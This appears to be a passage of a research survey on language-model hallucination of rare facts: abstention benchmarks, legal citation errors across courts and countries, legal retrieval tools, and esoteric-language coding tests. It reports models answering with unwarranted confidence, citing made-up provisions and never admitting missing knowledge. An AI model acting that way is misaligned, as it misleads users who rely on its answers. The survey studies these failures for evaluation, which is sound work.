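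Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt such penalties, because they doubt that a few hallucination tests can outweigh all the other benchmarks. They also want the instructions to state the threshold, as some school exams do. If the threshold isn't stated, a model cautious enough for a strict grader will do badly with a lenient one.

They argue from incentives that benchmarks cause hallucination to persist, but they did not test this by training a model under different scoring rules. Developers who face the same incentives have produced very different models. In March 2026, xAI's Grok 4.20 set a record for not hallucinating while scoring well below its rivals on general ability, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*.

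### AA-Omniscience

That record came from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. Researchers at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave models 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept those that were hard for leading models. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. The model has no search or other tools, and is told that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

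A second model sorts the answers into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstained (a). The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The instructions don't give that threshold. The researchers also report a hallucination rate, i / (p + i + a), which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, rather than among all its answers.

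Grok 4 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Each failed to get 61% of the questions right, so Grok 4 answered 0.64 × 61 = 39% of the whole test wrongly and GPT-5 0.81 × 61 = 49%. That gives them indexes of about 0 and −10. They would tie on a benchmark that counts only correct answers, but GPT-5 gave about 600 more wrong answers over the 6,000 questions. This fits GPT-5's behaviour in Mohammadi and colleagues' coding trials, where it never reported that it lacked the facts it needed.

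The highest index at launch was only 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. The researchers acknowledge this weakness in the index but note that no model came close to refusing everything. The model that refused most often attempted 42% of the questions.

Scores have risen quickly since then. In April 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported a record accuracy of 57% for GPT-5.5 and a hallucination rate of 86%. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* gives later figures for two models that respond in opposite ways when they don't know an answer. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the rounded figures in the first two.

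| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49 | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 51% | 15% | 7 | 44 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 19 | 44 |

GPT-6 Astra gets 12 more questions right than Gemini 4 Argon out of every 100, and 12 more wrong, so the index ranks them level. Which one is better depends on what an error costs. Somebody who checks every answer anyway would prefer Astra. If each error cost nine times what a right answer was worth, Argon would score −15 and Astra −107, and both would do worse than a model that refused to answer at all. (They might abstain more often if the instructions stated such a penalty.)

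In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced its *AA-Omniscience* test with a harder version, v1.1, that leaves out questions most models could answer. As of early November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the v1.1 leaderboard with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but the published figures imply that it answered about 22 of every 100 questions wrongly. Carbon, with a hallucination rate of 11%, got about 59 right and 5 wrong. Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its rate on the old version was 15%, so results from the two versions are not comparable.

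Leaked questions don't seem to explain the high scores. The company has published some questions and kept the rest private, and across 86 models the average difference between scores on the two sets was only 0.2 points. This comparison can miss gains from practice at a type of question, as the MuSR experiment showed. Such practice could teach a model when to abstain, but it could hardly teach it thousands of unrelated facts.

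A high score on this benchmark is only indirect evidence of how well a model handles rare facts. The researchers selected questions for difficulty and did not count how often the answers appear in training data. The answers come from published sources, and fewer than 2% of the original questions concerned information that first appeared in 2025. The test therefore covers specialist knowledge that models could have trained on, but nothing from a company's private files.

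Abstention now also counts towards a widely quoted general ranking, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains that the index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination on it. This partly does what Kalai and colleagues asked for, though a model that refused every question would still get a third of the points available for this test.

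### Unfamiliar wording and the signal of truth

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some internal signal that separates what it has learned from what it is making up. Researchers have found signs of such a signal in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a statement. A small classifier trained on these activations can often distinguish true statements from false ones.

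In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether this signal persists when statements are reworded. They altered true and false statements from four datasets by adding typing errors, negating them, rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. For models with public training data, they confirmed that high-perplexity statements contain word sequences that are rarer in that data.

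The researchers scored each classifier by the probability that it would rank a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, the score was at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original wording. The score fell steadily for all ten models in the study as the wording became less familiar. It also fell when the researchers asked the model directly whether a statement was true instead of using its activations. The decline was about four times as steep on statements made from MMLU questions as on the simple statements.

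The researchers trained a new classifier for each kind of rewording, so unfamiliar text does not fully explain the decline. The signal weakened even for questions that the model answered correctly in an ordinary test. Typing errors can make a statement hard for anyone to understand, which may account for some of the loss, but they don't explain the loss on clean translations. Larger versions of Llama 3.1 were no more robust than smaller ones, and possibly less so. The largest model in the study had 70 billion weights, and nobody has shown that the strongest models of 2026 have the same weakness.

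If the weakness persists, a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience may not carry over to questions about a company's own documents. The benchmark's questions are in clear, standard English, but an internal specification may be full of abbreviations and product codes. A model could then lack a fact and also have no reliable signal that it is missing.

More training text on a subject might not be enough to strengthen the signal. Haller and colleagues found that the signal held up better for some MMLU topics, such as marketing and sociology, than for others, such as history. The amount of training data on each topic did not explain the difference.

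## The law of lower courts and smaller jurisdictions

Law is full of arbitrary facts, such as the 21 days a California landlord has to return a tenant's deposit. Many websites explain the best-known rules, but few people write about most trial-court decisions or a county's noise ordinance.

### Why some law is scarce in training data

American statutes, ordinances and judgments are in the public domain, but they are hard to collect. For *Freeing the Law with LOCUS*, Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues (2026) tried to collect the local codes of the whole United States. Cities and counties mostly publish their codes through commercial platforms built for reading in a browser, and no central register lists which platform hosts which town. The researchers also ran into anti-bot measures and 15-second delays between requests. They wrote separate download programs for the major platforms, collected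 other codes by hand, and gathered about 7 million pages from 9,239 cities and counties. An ordinary web crawler does none of this. Benchmarks lack local law too, since none of the 162 tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, involves a local ordinance.

A model can also learn a law from what people write about it, but much legal commentary requires a subscription or is under copyright. Law firms and bloggers publish free explanations of famous statutes, while an obscure statute may have only paid commentary.

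Laws also change. According to *What Do City Codes Say About Climate Risk?* (2026), the two largest platforms for American municipal codes publish one current text per city and update it with each amendment. A copy crawled in 2023 doesn't show whether the council later replaced a section.

### Three levels of American courts

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) was the first large measurement of how well models know case law. It tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, which are long out of date, so its error rates don't describe current models, but its design is still instructive. The study sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals below it, and the district courts, which hold trials. The models had to complete 14 tasks without any documents, from naming the court that decided a case to stating the case's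 central holding (the legal principle it established).

"Large Legal Fictions" checked answers to nine tasks against legal databases. The other five tasks had no answer key, so the study asked each question twice and counted an error when the two answers contradicted each other. This method gives only a minimum error rate, because a model can repeat the same mistake. On questions with an answer key, error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

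Across all tasks combined, errors were least common for the Supreme Court and most common for the district courts. This pattern was less regular in GPT-4's results on four of the tasks.

| GPT-4's error rate | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the court | 0% | 49.1% | 83.1% |
| Name the opinion's author | 79.9% | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| Give the citation | 68.9% | 46.8% | 27.0% |
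| State the central holding (minimum) | 60% | 83% | 77% |

The first row mostly reflects the number of possible answers. The question included the case's citation, which reveals the level of the court, so the model had 1, 13 or 94 possible courts to choose from. The third row shows the opposite trend, probably because Dahl and colleagues did not count refusals as errors. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 declined to give a citation for about 10% of Supreme Court cases, 25% of appeals cases and 39% of district cases. In the last row, the Supreme Court is clearly ahead, but the difference between the two lower levels is within the sampling error for 100 cases each.

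The models' performance also varied among the courts of appeals, most of which cover a region called a circuit. The models did best on the Ninth (California and its neighbours), Second (New York), Third and First Circuits, and worse on circuits in the middle of the country. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, although lawyers generally consider it the most influential appeals court.

Comparing Supreme Court cases with one another avoids the problem of unequal numbers of courts. Dahl and colleagues ranked the court's cases by their position in the citation network. For three of the four models, errors fell sharply above about the 90th percentile. Errors were also more common for the court's oldest and newest decisions than for those from 1953 to 1969.

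### One legal problem in three cities

Comparing a model's knowledge of two legal systems is difficult because the systems contain different laws. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) borrowed a solution from comparative law by starting from practical problems and asking how each place solves them. They took 100 problems from a Reddit forum for legal advice, 25 each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. They rewrote each as a short scenario, removed anything that gave away its location, and then set it in Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

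For each scenario, the model had to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarise it. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from late 2024. They asked each question ten times and kept the response that appeared most often, word for word. That left 900 responses, and two lawyers compared the summaries with the text of the cited provisions. They labelled each summary accurate, a minor hallucination (right in most essential respects) or a major hallucination. They used a fourth label when the model had replied that no written law applied.

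In one scenario, the question was what happens to a criminal case if the defendant flees before the final court date. One model's answer for Sydney was that the court could proceed without the defendant and issue an arrest warrant. The answer cited section 176(1) of the Crimes (Administration of Sentences) Act 1999, a real New South Wales statute, as letting a court issue a warrant if an offender breaks a promise to appear. The section is actually about offenders who want to apply to the Supreme Court because they believe the authorities revoked their parole or correction order on false information. The lawyers labelled this a major hallucination.

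The model made a minor error on the Californian deposit. It gave the correct limit of 21 days but cited subsection (g)(1) of the statute instead of (h)(1). A model would make this kind of error if it had learned the older text and an amendment had since inserted a new subsection.

The table gives the share of responses with any hallucination, and the share with a major one in brackets.

| Model | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
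|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% (13%) | 58% (40%) | 55% (38%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% (25%) | 57% (36%) | 65% (46%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% (34%) | 49% (36%) | 63% (54%) |
| All three | 45% (24%) | 55% (37%) | 61% (46%) |

Curran and colleagues used a chi-square test to check whether chance could explain the differences between cities. The models hallucinated in 483 of the 900 responses, so one would expect 161 in each city if place made no difference. The actual numbers were 136, 164 and 183. The chi-square statistic, which measures how far the actual numbers are from the expected ones, is 14.99. Chance alone would produce a value that large less than once in 1,000 times. For major hallucinations the statistic is 32.07, which is even less likely to arise by chance.

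This test treats the 900 responses as independent, but the three models answered the same questions and cited the same law about 40% of the time, so the result is less certain than it looks. Testing each model separately avoids this problem. In those tests, the difference in major hallucinations was still significant for all three models, but the difference in hallucinations overall was significant only for Claude.

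The percentages cover only citations and summaries. The lawyers did not grade the legal advice itself, which can be good even when the model cites the wrong section.

### Newer models and other countries

More recent tests still find large differences in accuracy between bodies of law. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three freely available models which article of a data protection law governs a given matter, such as sending data abroad. The models named the right article for 94% to 100% of the questions about the European Union's law, the GDPR, but only 7% to 40% of those about Saudi Arabia's. For most of the remaining Saudi questions, they gave a wrong article number, although the instructions let them reply that they were unsure.

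Alrajeh asked every question in both Arabic and English, and the language made no consistent difference. Because of usage limits, she collected only 372 of 720 planned responses, including 55 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the difference in results between the two laws is far larger than the sampling error. That difference may be smaller for the strongest paid models, which she did not test.

Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, tested the stored knowledge of two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning turned down or off. Feng asked for three income limits for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, in every state and the District of Columbia. Each limit was to be expressed as a percentage of the official poverty level. The models were right 48% to 68% of the time on the limits for pregnant women and infants, but only 21%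 to 28% on the limit for parents. Many states set the parents' limit in dollars, so its percentage changes every year, and the models often gave an earlier year's figure. All three limits covered the same states, so state size cannot explain the difference.

Some answers were correct for a different state. For example, a model gave New York's limit of 405% for infants in New Mexico. GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's current figure twice in a row for 25 of the 153 questions, and Claude did so for 10. Feng left out answers that matched the state's own past figures or other ways of reporting them. For instance, a model gave 41% for parents in Oklahoma, which is Iowa's current figure, but Oklahoma had also used 41% in 2018. Without this check, the counts would have been 47 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 for Claude.

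For *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,042 questions in Spanish and gave them to 15 models without search. The format of the question mattered a great deal. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. On questions that required a written answer, no model averaged more than 0.45 out of 1 for agreement with an expert's answer. Written answers could earn partial credit and lose points for omissions, so a score of 0.45 doesn't mean that 45% of the answers were right. Only about half of the legal provisions that the models cited were correct, which a multiple-choice test would not have shown. The study didn't compare Colombia with a larger country, so it doesn't show how much of the difficulty is specific to Colombia.

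Outside the United States, too, court decisions seem to be harder for models than statutes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent the models mentioned. The hallucination rate was 66.9% for precedents and 14.8% for laws.

Some benchmarks exclude the law that models recall least reliably. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies the law of China, California and Germany to the same facts, such as a 16-year-old buying an online membership. In its tests, models often reached the right conclusion but struggled to cite the right law. However, the benchmark includes a question only if three strong models agreed on the answer and cited the expected sources. This filter removes badly written questions, but also good questions about provisions that those models can't recall. Scores on the benchmark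 therefore probably overstate how well models recall the law.

### Rarity and the rival explanations

If rarity causes these errors, models should do worse on laws that appear in fewer training documents. Kandpal and colleagues counted training documents for facts about people and places, but none of these studies did so for laws, so the case that rarity is the cause depends on ruling out other explanations.

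Some law may be harder than other law. New South Wales tenancy law, for example, could be more difficult to summarise than California's. But this can't account for the Saudi results, because finding the article on sending data abroad requires no more legal reasoning in the Saudi law than in the GDPR. The number of possible answers can't explain them either. The Saudi law has 43 articles and the GDPR has 99, so a blind guess is more likely to be right for the Saudi law.

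Differences in how places organise their law may also explain why the models made more errors for some cities than for others. California puts much of its law into a few large codes, and the models cited only 37 different laws for Los Angeles, compared with 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. But Sydney had the most errors, whereas London should have had the most if scattered law were the main problem. Only 0.5% of the responses cited a law that did not exist, and most errors concerned the section number or its content.

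The lawyers' judgement could also have affected the comparison between cities. They agreed fairly well on the responses they both labelled (a kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Each labelled an equal share from every city, so one strict lawyer would have raised all three rates. But both worked in Melbourne and may have noticed more mistakes in Australian law. Such bias cannot explain the Saudi and Medicaid results, because a program scored those answers.

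The best evidence in *Place Matters* that rarer law leads to more hallucination comes from Sydney, where employment law is mostly federal and tenancy law is set by the state. On employment questions, the models hallucinated in 41% of responses for Sydney and 43% for Los Angeles. On housing questions, the rates were 79% and 55%. All 32 responses that cited the state's Residential Tenancies Act contained an error, compared with 39% of those that cited the federal Fair Work Act. Comparing the two areas of law within Sydney holds the city and the lawyers constant, though each of the four hallucination rates comes from only 75 responses.

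A jurisdiction's population is a poor guide to how rare its law is in training data. Curran and colleagues suggest that California, with 39 million people, may generate more legal text than New South Wales, with 8 million. But the law that applies in London covers more people than California's does, and answers about London still contained more errors. The D.C. Circuit's results are similarly puzzling, because one would expect an influential court to attract a lot of commentary.

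The effects of changes in the law are also hard to separate from the effects of scarce training text. Saudi Arabia issued its data protection law in 2021 and amended it in 2023, so the models may have learned from a few documents, some of them out of date. Scarce and outdated training text probably causes much of the difference between jurisdictions, but nobody yet knows how much.

### Legal search tools

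Legal research companies use retrieval to supply information a model lacks. Their tools search a database of cases and statutes, add relevant passages to the model's prompt and have it write an answer with citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) tested commercial tools, including Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the tools in that study still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models in *Large Legal Fictions*. *Hallucination-Free?* and *Large Legal Fictions* used different questions, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how much retrieval helped.

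These tools can cite a real case that doesn't support the answer. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an American public defender describes asking such a tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might reply that the state's courts are split and cite a case that doesn't show this. A lawyer who only checks that the case exists would miss the error.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight retrieval systems on the GDPR in English and Luxembourg's civil code in French. Each system combined one of two search methods with one of four models. The best system paired GPT-5 with a keyword search, and 20.1% of its GDPR answers and 8.3% of its Luxembourg answers contained at least one claim that the evidence did not support. The worst systems used a small Llama model, and nearly half of their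 answers contained such claims.

It is unclear whether the best system handled Luxembourg's law better or worse than the GDPR. Unsupported claims appeared in 8.3% of the Luxembourg answers, a lower share than for the GDPR, which seems to suggest that retrieval can close the gap even for a country of fewer than a million people. But the GDPR answers were more than twice as long and had more room for errors. As a share of all claims, the rates were almost equal, at 1.5% for the GDPR and 1.2% for Luxembourg. Das and colleagues also counted answers containing a claim that the evidence contradicted, and by this measure Luxembourg did worse, at 16.6% compared with 10.7%. Contradicted claims should be a subset of unsupported ones, so the 8.3% and 16.6% figures cannot both be right if they refer to the same evidence.

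A search tool must find the relevant rules and also identify which one applies, since an American town, its county and its state may all have rules on the same subject. Alrajeh asked the models which article of the Saudi law sets certain deadlines. These deadlines appear only in separate regulations, so the correct answer was that no article sets them, but in six of nine cases the models named one. A search tool could make the same mistake unless its database records whether each text is a statute or a regulation and whether it is still in force.

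Companies change their products faster than new tests of them are published. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that each study covers particular tools on particular tasks, so a figure from 2024 is weak evidence of how the current version of the same product performs.

### Training on local statutes

Another way to fill the gap is to train a model on the law itself. Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) did this for German law in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, using two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They generated practice questions from the statutes because an existing dataset of German legal questions came from an internet forum and had a doubtful licence. A language model wrote questions of increasing difficulty about each section, ranging from the section's content to its application in an invented dispute. A reviewer model then removed questions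 that the statute did not answer, which left 23,905 of 31,777.

The table shows the results on the German civil code. A language model graded the written answers.

| | Written answers correct | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 39.2% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 59.2% | 68.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B before training | 36.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B after training | 76.4% | 75.1% |
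| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 74.7% | 78.8% |

Gemma caught up with GPT-5 on written answers, but about a quarter of its answers were still wrong. When the researchers produced the practice questions with a simpler method and no review, Llama's score on another set of German legal questions fell from 43.0% to 35.4%.

Bashir and colleagues kept every section used in the test out of the training questions, so Gemma could not have learned the answers from those questions. Its 40-point gain may come from learning related sections of the civil code, or from learning to write the kind of answer that the grader expected. The gain was much smaller on multiple-choice questions, where style doesn't matter, which suggests that style explains a good part of the improvement. The 40 points therefore don't measure how much more of the code Gemma learned.

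This approach would be harder to apply to local ordinances because the United States has thousands of local codes, whereas Germany's civil code is a single, well-known text. A model trained on local codes would also go out of date whenever a council amended one.

### Asking the same question several times

A user with neither a search tool nor a specially trained model can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Guessed answers may differ each time. In *Place Matters*, responses that recurred more often among the ten samples were less likely to contain a hallucination. The rank correlation between agreement and the hallucination rate was −0.89 for all hallucinations and −0.94 for major ones, where −1 would mean that the rate fell with every step up in agreement.

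These correlations are less impressive than they look, because they compare the average error rates of ten groups of responses rather than individual responses. They show that more agreement generally means fewer errors, but they don't measure how many errors remain when a model's responses agree. For GPT-4o alone, the correlation was only −0.60.

Dahl and colleagues had measured this more directly by comparing each model's accuracy with its confidence, which they defined as the share of ten samples that matched its main answer. The average difference was 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2, and all the models were overconfident. Asking a model how sure it is doesn't seem to work better. In Alrajeh's test, the models gave an average confidence of 0.91 out of 1 for citations they had made up.

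The Medicaid test shows that a model's repeating an answer is not a good reason to trust it. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same figure twice for 142 of the 153 questions, and 62 of those figures were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 118 questions, with 51 wrong, so more than 40% of each model's repeated answers were errors. Two samples are a weaker check than ten, and Feng ran GPT-5.6 Sol at a setting that minimises random variation. But more samples would not help if a model has learned only Oklahoma's limit for 2018, because it could give that figure every time. Disagreement between samples is still a good reason to check an answer.

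Asking several models has a similar weakness. In the Colombian test, models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, from which Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group as a whole knows the answers. But with four options per question, 15 models guessing independently at random would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time.

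## Familiar problems in unfamiliar languages and invented statutes

Real legal systems differ in more than how familiar they are to a model, so researchers can get a cleaner comparison by keeping a problem the same and changing only the language or rules the model must use. If a model can reverse a word in Python but not in an obscure language, the reversal itself isn't the obstacle. Ideally, the two versions would differ only in how familiar the necessary knowledge is, but changing the language usually changes the difficulty too.

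Most of these tests put the unfamiliar rules in the prompt, so they measure how well a model applies knowledge it is given. A company needs the same ability when it gives a model an internal manual.

### Eighty problems in five esoteric languages

Hobbyists design esoteric programming languages as jokes or puzzles. Sharma and Chopra (2026) tested models on five of them in *EsoLang-Bench*. Brainfuck has only eight commands, each a single character. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer can read in four directions. Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda has functions but no variables. Shakespeare programs look like plays, and the adjectives in their dialogue set the values of numbers. All five languages can in principle compute anything that Python can. In May 2026, GitHub had 684,596 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck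 and 11 tagged Shakespeare.

The benchmark has 80 problems in four levels of difficulty, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. A program must pass six tests to count as a solution. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received each language's documentation and had no web access. Sharma and Chopra tried five prompting strategies. One used the documentation alone, and another added three solved examples. The other three let the model revise its program up to five times after seeing the results of running it, and two of these used extra model calls to plan or criticise the work.

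When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the *EsoLang-Bench* website gave the best model's overall score as 3.8%, against about 90% on equivalent Python tasks. The revised paper reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. The highest score in any esoteric language was 11.2%, when GPT-5.4 solved nine Befunge-98 problems with the help of test results. No model solved any problem above the easiest level in any of the five languages, and none solved any in Whitespace. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised the average score by only 0.8 points.

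### The same program in Python and in Brainfuck

These two Python lines read a pair of digits, such as 34, and print their sum:

```
a, b = input()
print(int(a) + int(b))
```

This Brainfuck program does the same job, provided the sum is below 10:

```
,>,[<+>-]++++++[<-------->-]<.
```

Brainfuck works on a row of memory cells that hold small numbers. Each comma reads one character as a numerical code, so "3" becomes 51 and "4" becomes 52. The first pair of brackets moves the second number into the first cell one unit at a time, which makes 103. Because the codes for digits start at 48, the total is 48 too high. The second pair subtracts 8 six times, leaving 55, the code for "7", and the full stop prints it.

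Given 5 and 7, the Python program prints 12, but the Brainfuck program prints "<", the character with code 60. Handling larger and negative numbers takes far more code. In a later experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 needed a 24,500-character Brainfuck program to add two integers.

Brainfuck is therefore less familiar than Python and also much harder to write, so the drop in scores can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone. Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone can't explain scores this low either, because models have solved olympiad mathematics problems and do well in less common practical languages such as Rust. But olympiad proofs use ordinary mathematical notation, and Rust has variables and functions like most other languages, so neither example shows how a model would perform in a familiar language as awkward as Brainfuck.

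One of the researchers wrote working solutions to most of the problems from the same documentation. This proves that the tasks are possible, but not that an average programmer would do better than the models. The researchers concede they haven't proved that rarity is the cause. To test this, they suggest inventing a small language of matched complexity and varying how much of it a model sees in training.

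The results also don't closely track how rare a language is. Whitespace has more tagged projects than Befunge-98 (125 to 86), yet the models solved nothing in Whitespace and did best in Befunge-98. Similarity to a known language may matter more. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* tested four other languages, including Pyth, which is closely related to Python. According to Sharma and Chopra, examples in the prompt raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%, a much larger gain than the average for any of their own five languages.

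### Coding agents with an interpreter

Programmers learning an unfamiliar language normally write small programs, run them and keep the parts that work. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let models work this way. They gave the same 80 problems to six coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs. The agents could test their code as often as they liked and reuse earlier work, but could submit only three answers per problem to hidden tests. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter, the program that runs the code, was too slow.

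The table compares GPT-5.4's best score under the earlier prompting strategies with the agents' scores.

| Language | Tagged projects on GitHub | GPT-5.4, best prompting strategy | GPT-5.4 as agent | Claude Opus 4.6 as agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 81.3% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 80.0% | 5.0% |
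| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 87.5% | 7.5% |

GPT-5.4 had solved all the problems in Python, so its gap was at least 89 points in every language without these tools and almost zero with them. The change came from the harness, the software that gives a model tools and files. A gap measured without tools can therefore be a poor predictor of how the same model will perform with them.

The strongest agents often avoided writing Brainfuck and Befunge-98 by hand. When Opus had to add two integers in Brainfuck, its handwritten program failed. It then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code, and that code passed. In Python, it could name memory cells and reuse routines it had already tested. When Sharma and colleagues banned such generators, Opus's Brainfuck score fell from 64 problems to 27 and GPT-5.4's from 79 to 29. The ban also took away the agents' command line, which may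 explain part of the drop. Even so, GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems under the ban, compared with at most 5 in the earlier study.

GPT-5.4's perfect score in Whitespace casts doubt on Sharma and Chopra's explanation for its earlier zero, which was that the language rarely appears in training data. They also noted that models kept adding visible characters, such as formatting marks, which make a Whitespace program invalid. The three solved examples they list for Whitespace are among the 80 test problems, so a model could apparently have passed those by copying, but none did. However well the models understood the language, they probably struggled to write a program of invisible characters in a reply. As agents, they could save the program to a file and test it. Sharma and colleagues report that banning generators barely affected the agents' Whitespace scores.

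Tools helped weaker agents much less. In Brainfuck, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the 80 problems, GPT-5.4 mini solved 5 and Haiku solved 4. Giving these agents written advice based on Opus's strategy made little difference. The researchers then added a small library of working code for building generators, without solutions to any of the problems. Sonnet's score rose to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini's to 53, but Haiku solved only 7. A company with its own programming language might help a mid-range model more with tested helper code than with a style guide. However, the library came from sessions on the same 80 problems, so it may have suited them unusually well.

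Scores on ordinary coding tests had barely reflected these differences. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, Kimi K2.5 scored 83.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 84.1%, but over the four esoteric languages they averaged 11.3% and 99.7%, respectively. The two models ran in different harnesses, but GPT-5.4's results changed little when the researchers ran it in Kimi's harness for two of the languages.

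All of the agents could use an interpreter to see exactly what their programs did. An internal programming language usually has an interpreter too, but an ordinance or a dosing rule doesn't, so a model has to apply it correctly by reading alone.

### A statute made of nonsense words

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes applying a statute from solving school mathematics problems. The mathematics requires a few universal rules, which models learn in training, but a legislature could have written a statute's rules differently, so the model has to take them from the text in its prompt.

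*Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested GPT-3 on SARA, a set of invented cases about nine lightly edited sections of the US tax code. With the best prompt tried, GPT-3 answered 71 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing would get about 50. It was unclear how much of that score came from reading the statute, because GPT-3 had some prior knowledge of the law. It correctly identified eight of the nine sections by title and section number when shown their text.

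GPT-3's memory of the statute was also unreliable. One question, given without the statute's text, asked whether Alice's brother counted as a relative under section 152(d)(2)(A). GPT-3 answered yes, but that paragraph covers children, and brothers come under paragraph (B). When a test uses real law, a model can therefore answer correctly from memory rather than from the text in the prompt, and faulty memory can interfere with its reading of that text.

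To avoid this problem, Blair-Stanek and colleagues wrote a program that generates statutes out of nonsense words. Here is a small example of the same kind:

- Section 1(a): "Morvent" means any taskel or any plimmer.
- Section 1(b): "Taskel" means any orrow or any quenby.
- Section 1(c): "Plimmer" means any drasset or any fennick.

This statute is two wide because each definition lists two things, and two deep because it takes two steps to get from a drasset to a morvent. Suppose Dana is a drasset. Does section 1(b) apply to her? Section 1(c) makes Dana a plimmer, and section 1(a) then makes her a morvent. Section 1(b) covers only orrows and quenbies, so it does not apply. Nobody can answer from memory, because the words have no meaning outside the statute.

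GPT-3 correctly answered 78% of 1,000 such questions, half of which had yes as the correct answer. Almost all its mistakes in these tests were claims that a section applied when it didn't. Rewriting the statutes as plain numbered sentences made almost no difference overall, so the legal layout was not the problem. When the prompt included two solved examples, the model correctly answered every question about two-wide, two-deep statutes, but only 81% of those about statutes three wide and three deep.

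The jump from 78% to 100% suggests that GPT-3 had partly misunderstood the question. An example or two shows what it means for a section to "apply", which a lawyer would already know. GPT-3's accuracy also depended on the wording, ranging from 52% to 77% across seven ways of asking the same question.

GPT-3 is far too old for its scores to describe current models. The method still works, though, because a program can generate a new statute for every test. These statutes are much simpler than real ones, with no exceptions, amounts or ambiguous terms. CL-bench, a newer benchmark, supplies whole fictional legal systems.

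### Real tax law with altered numbers

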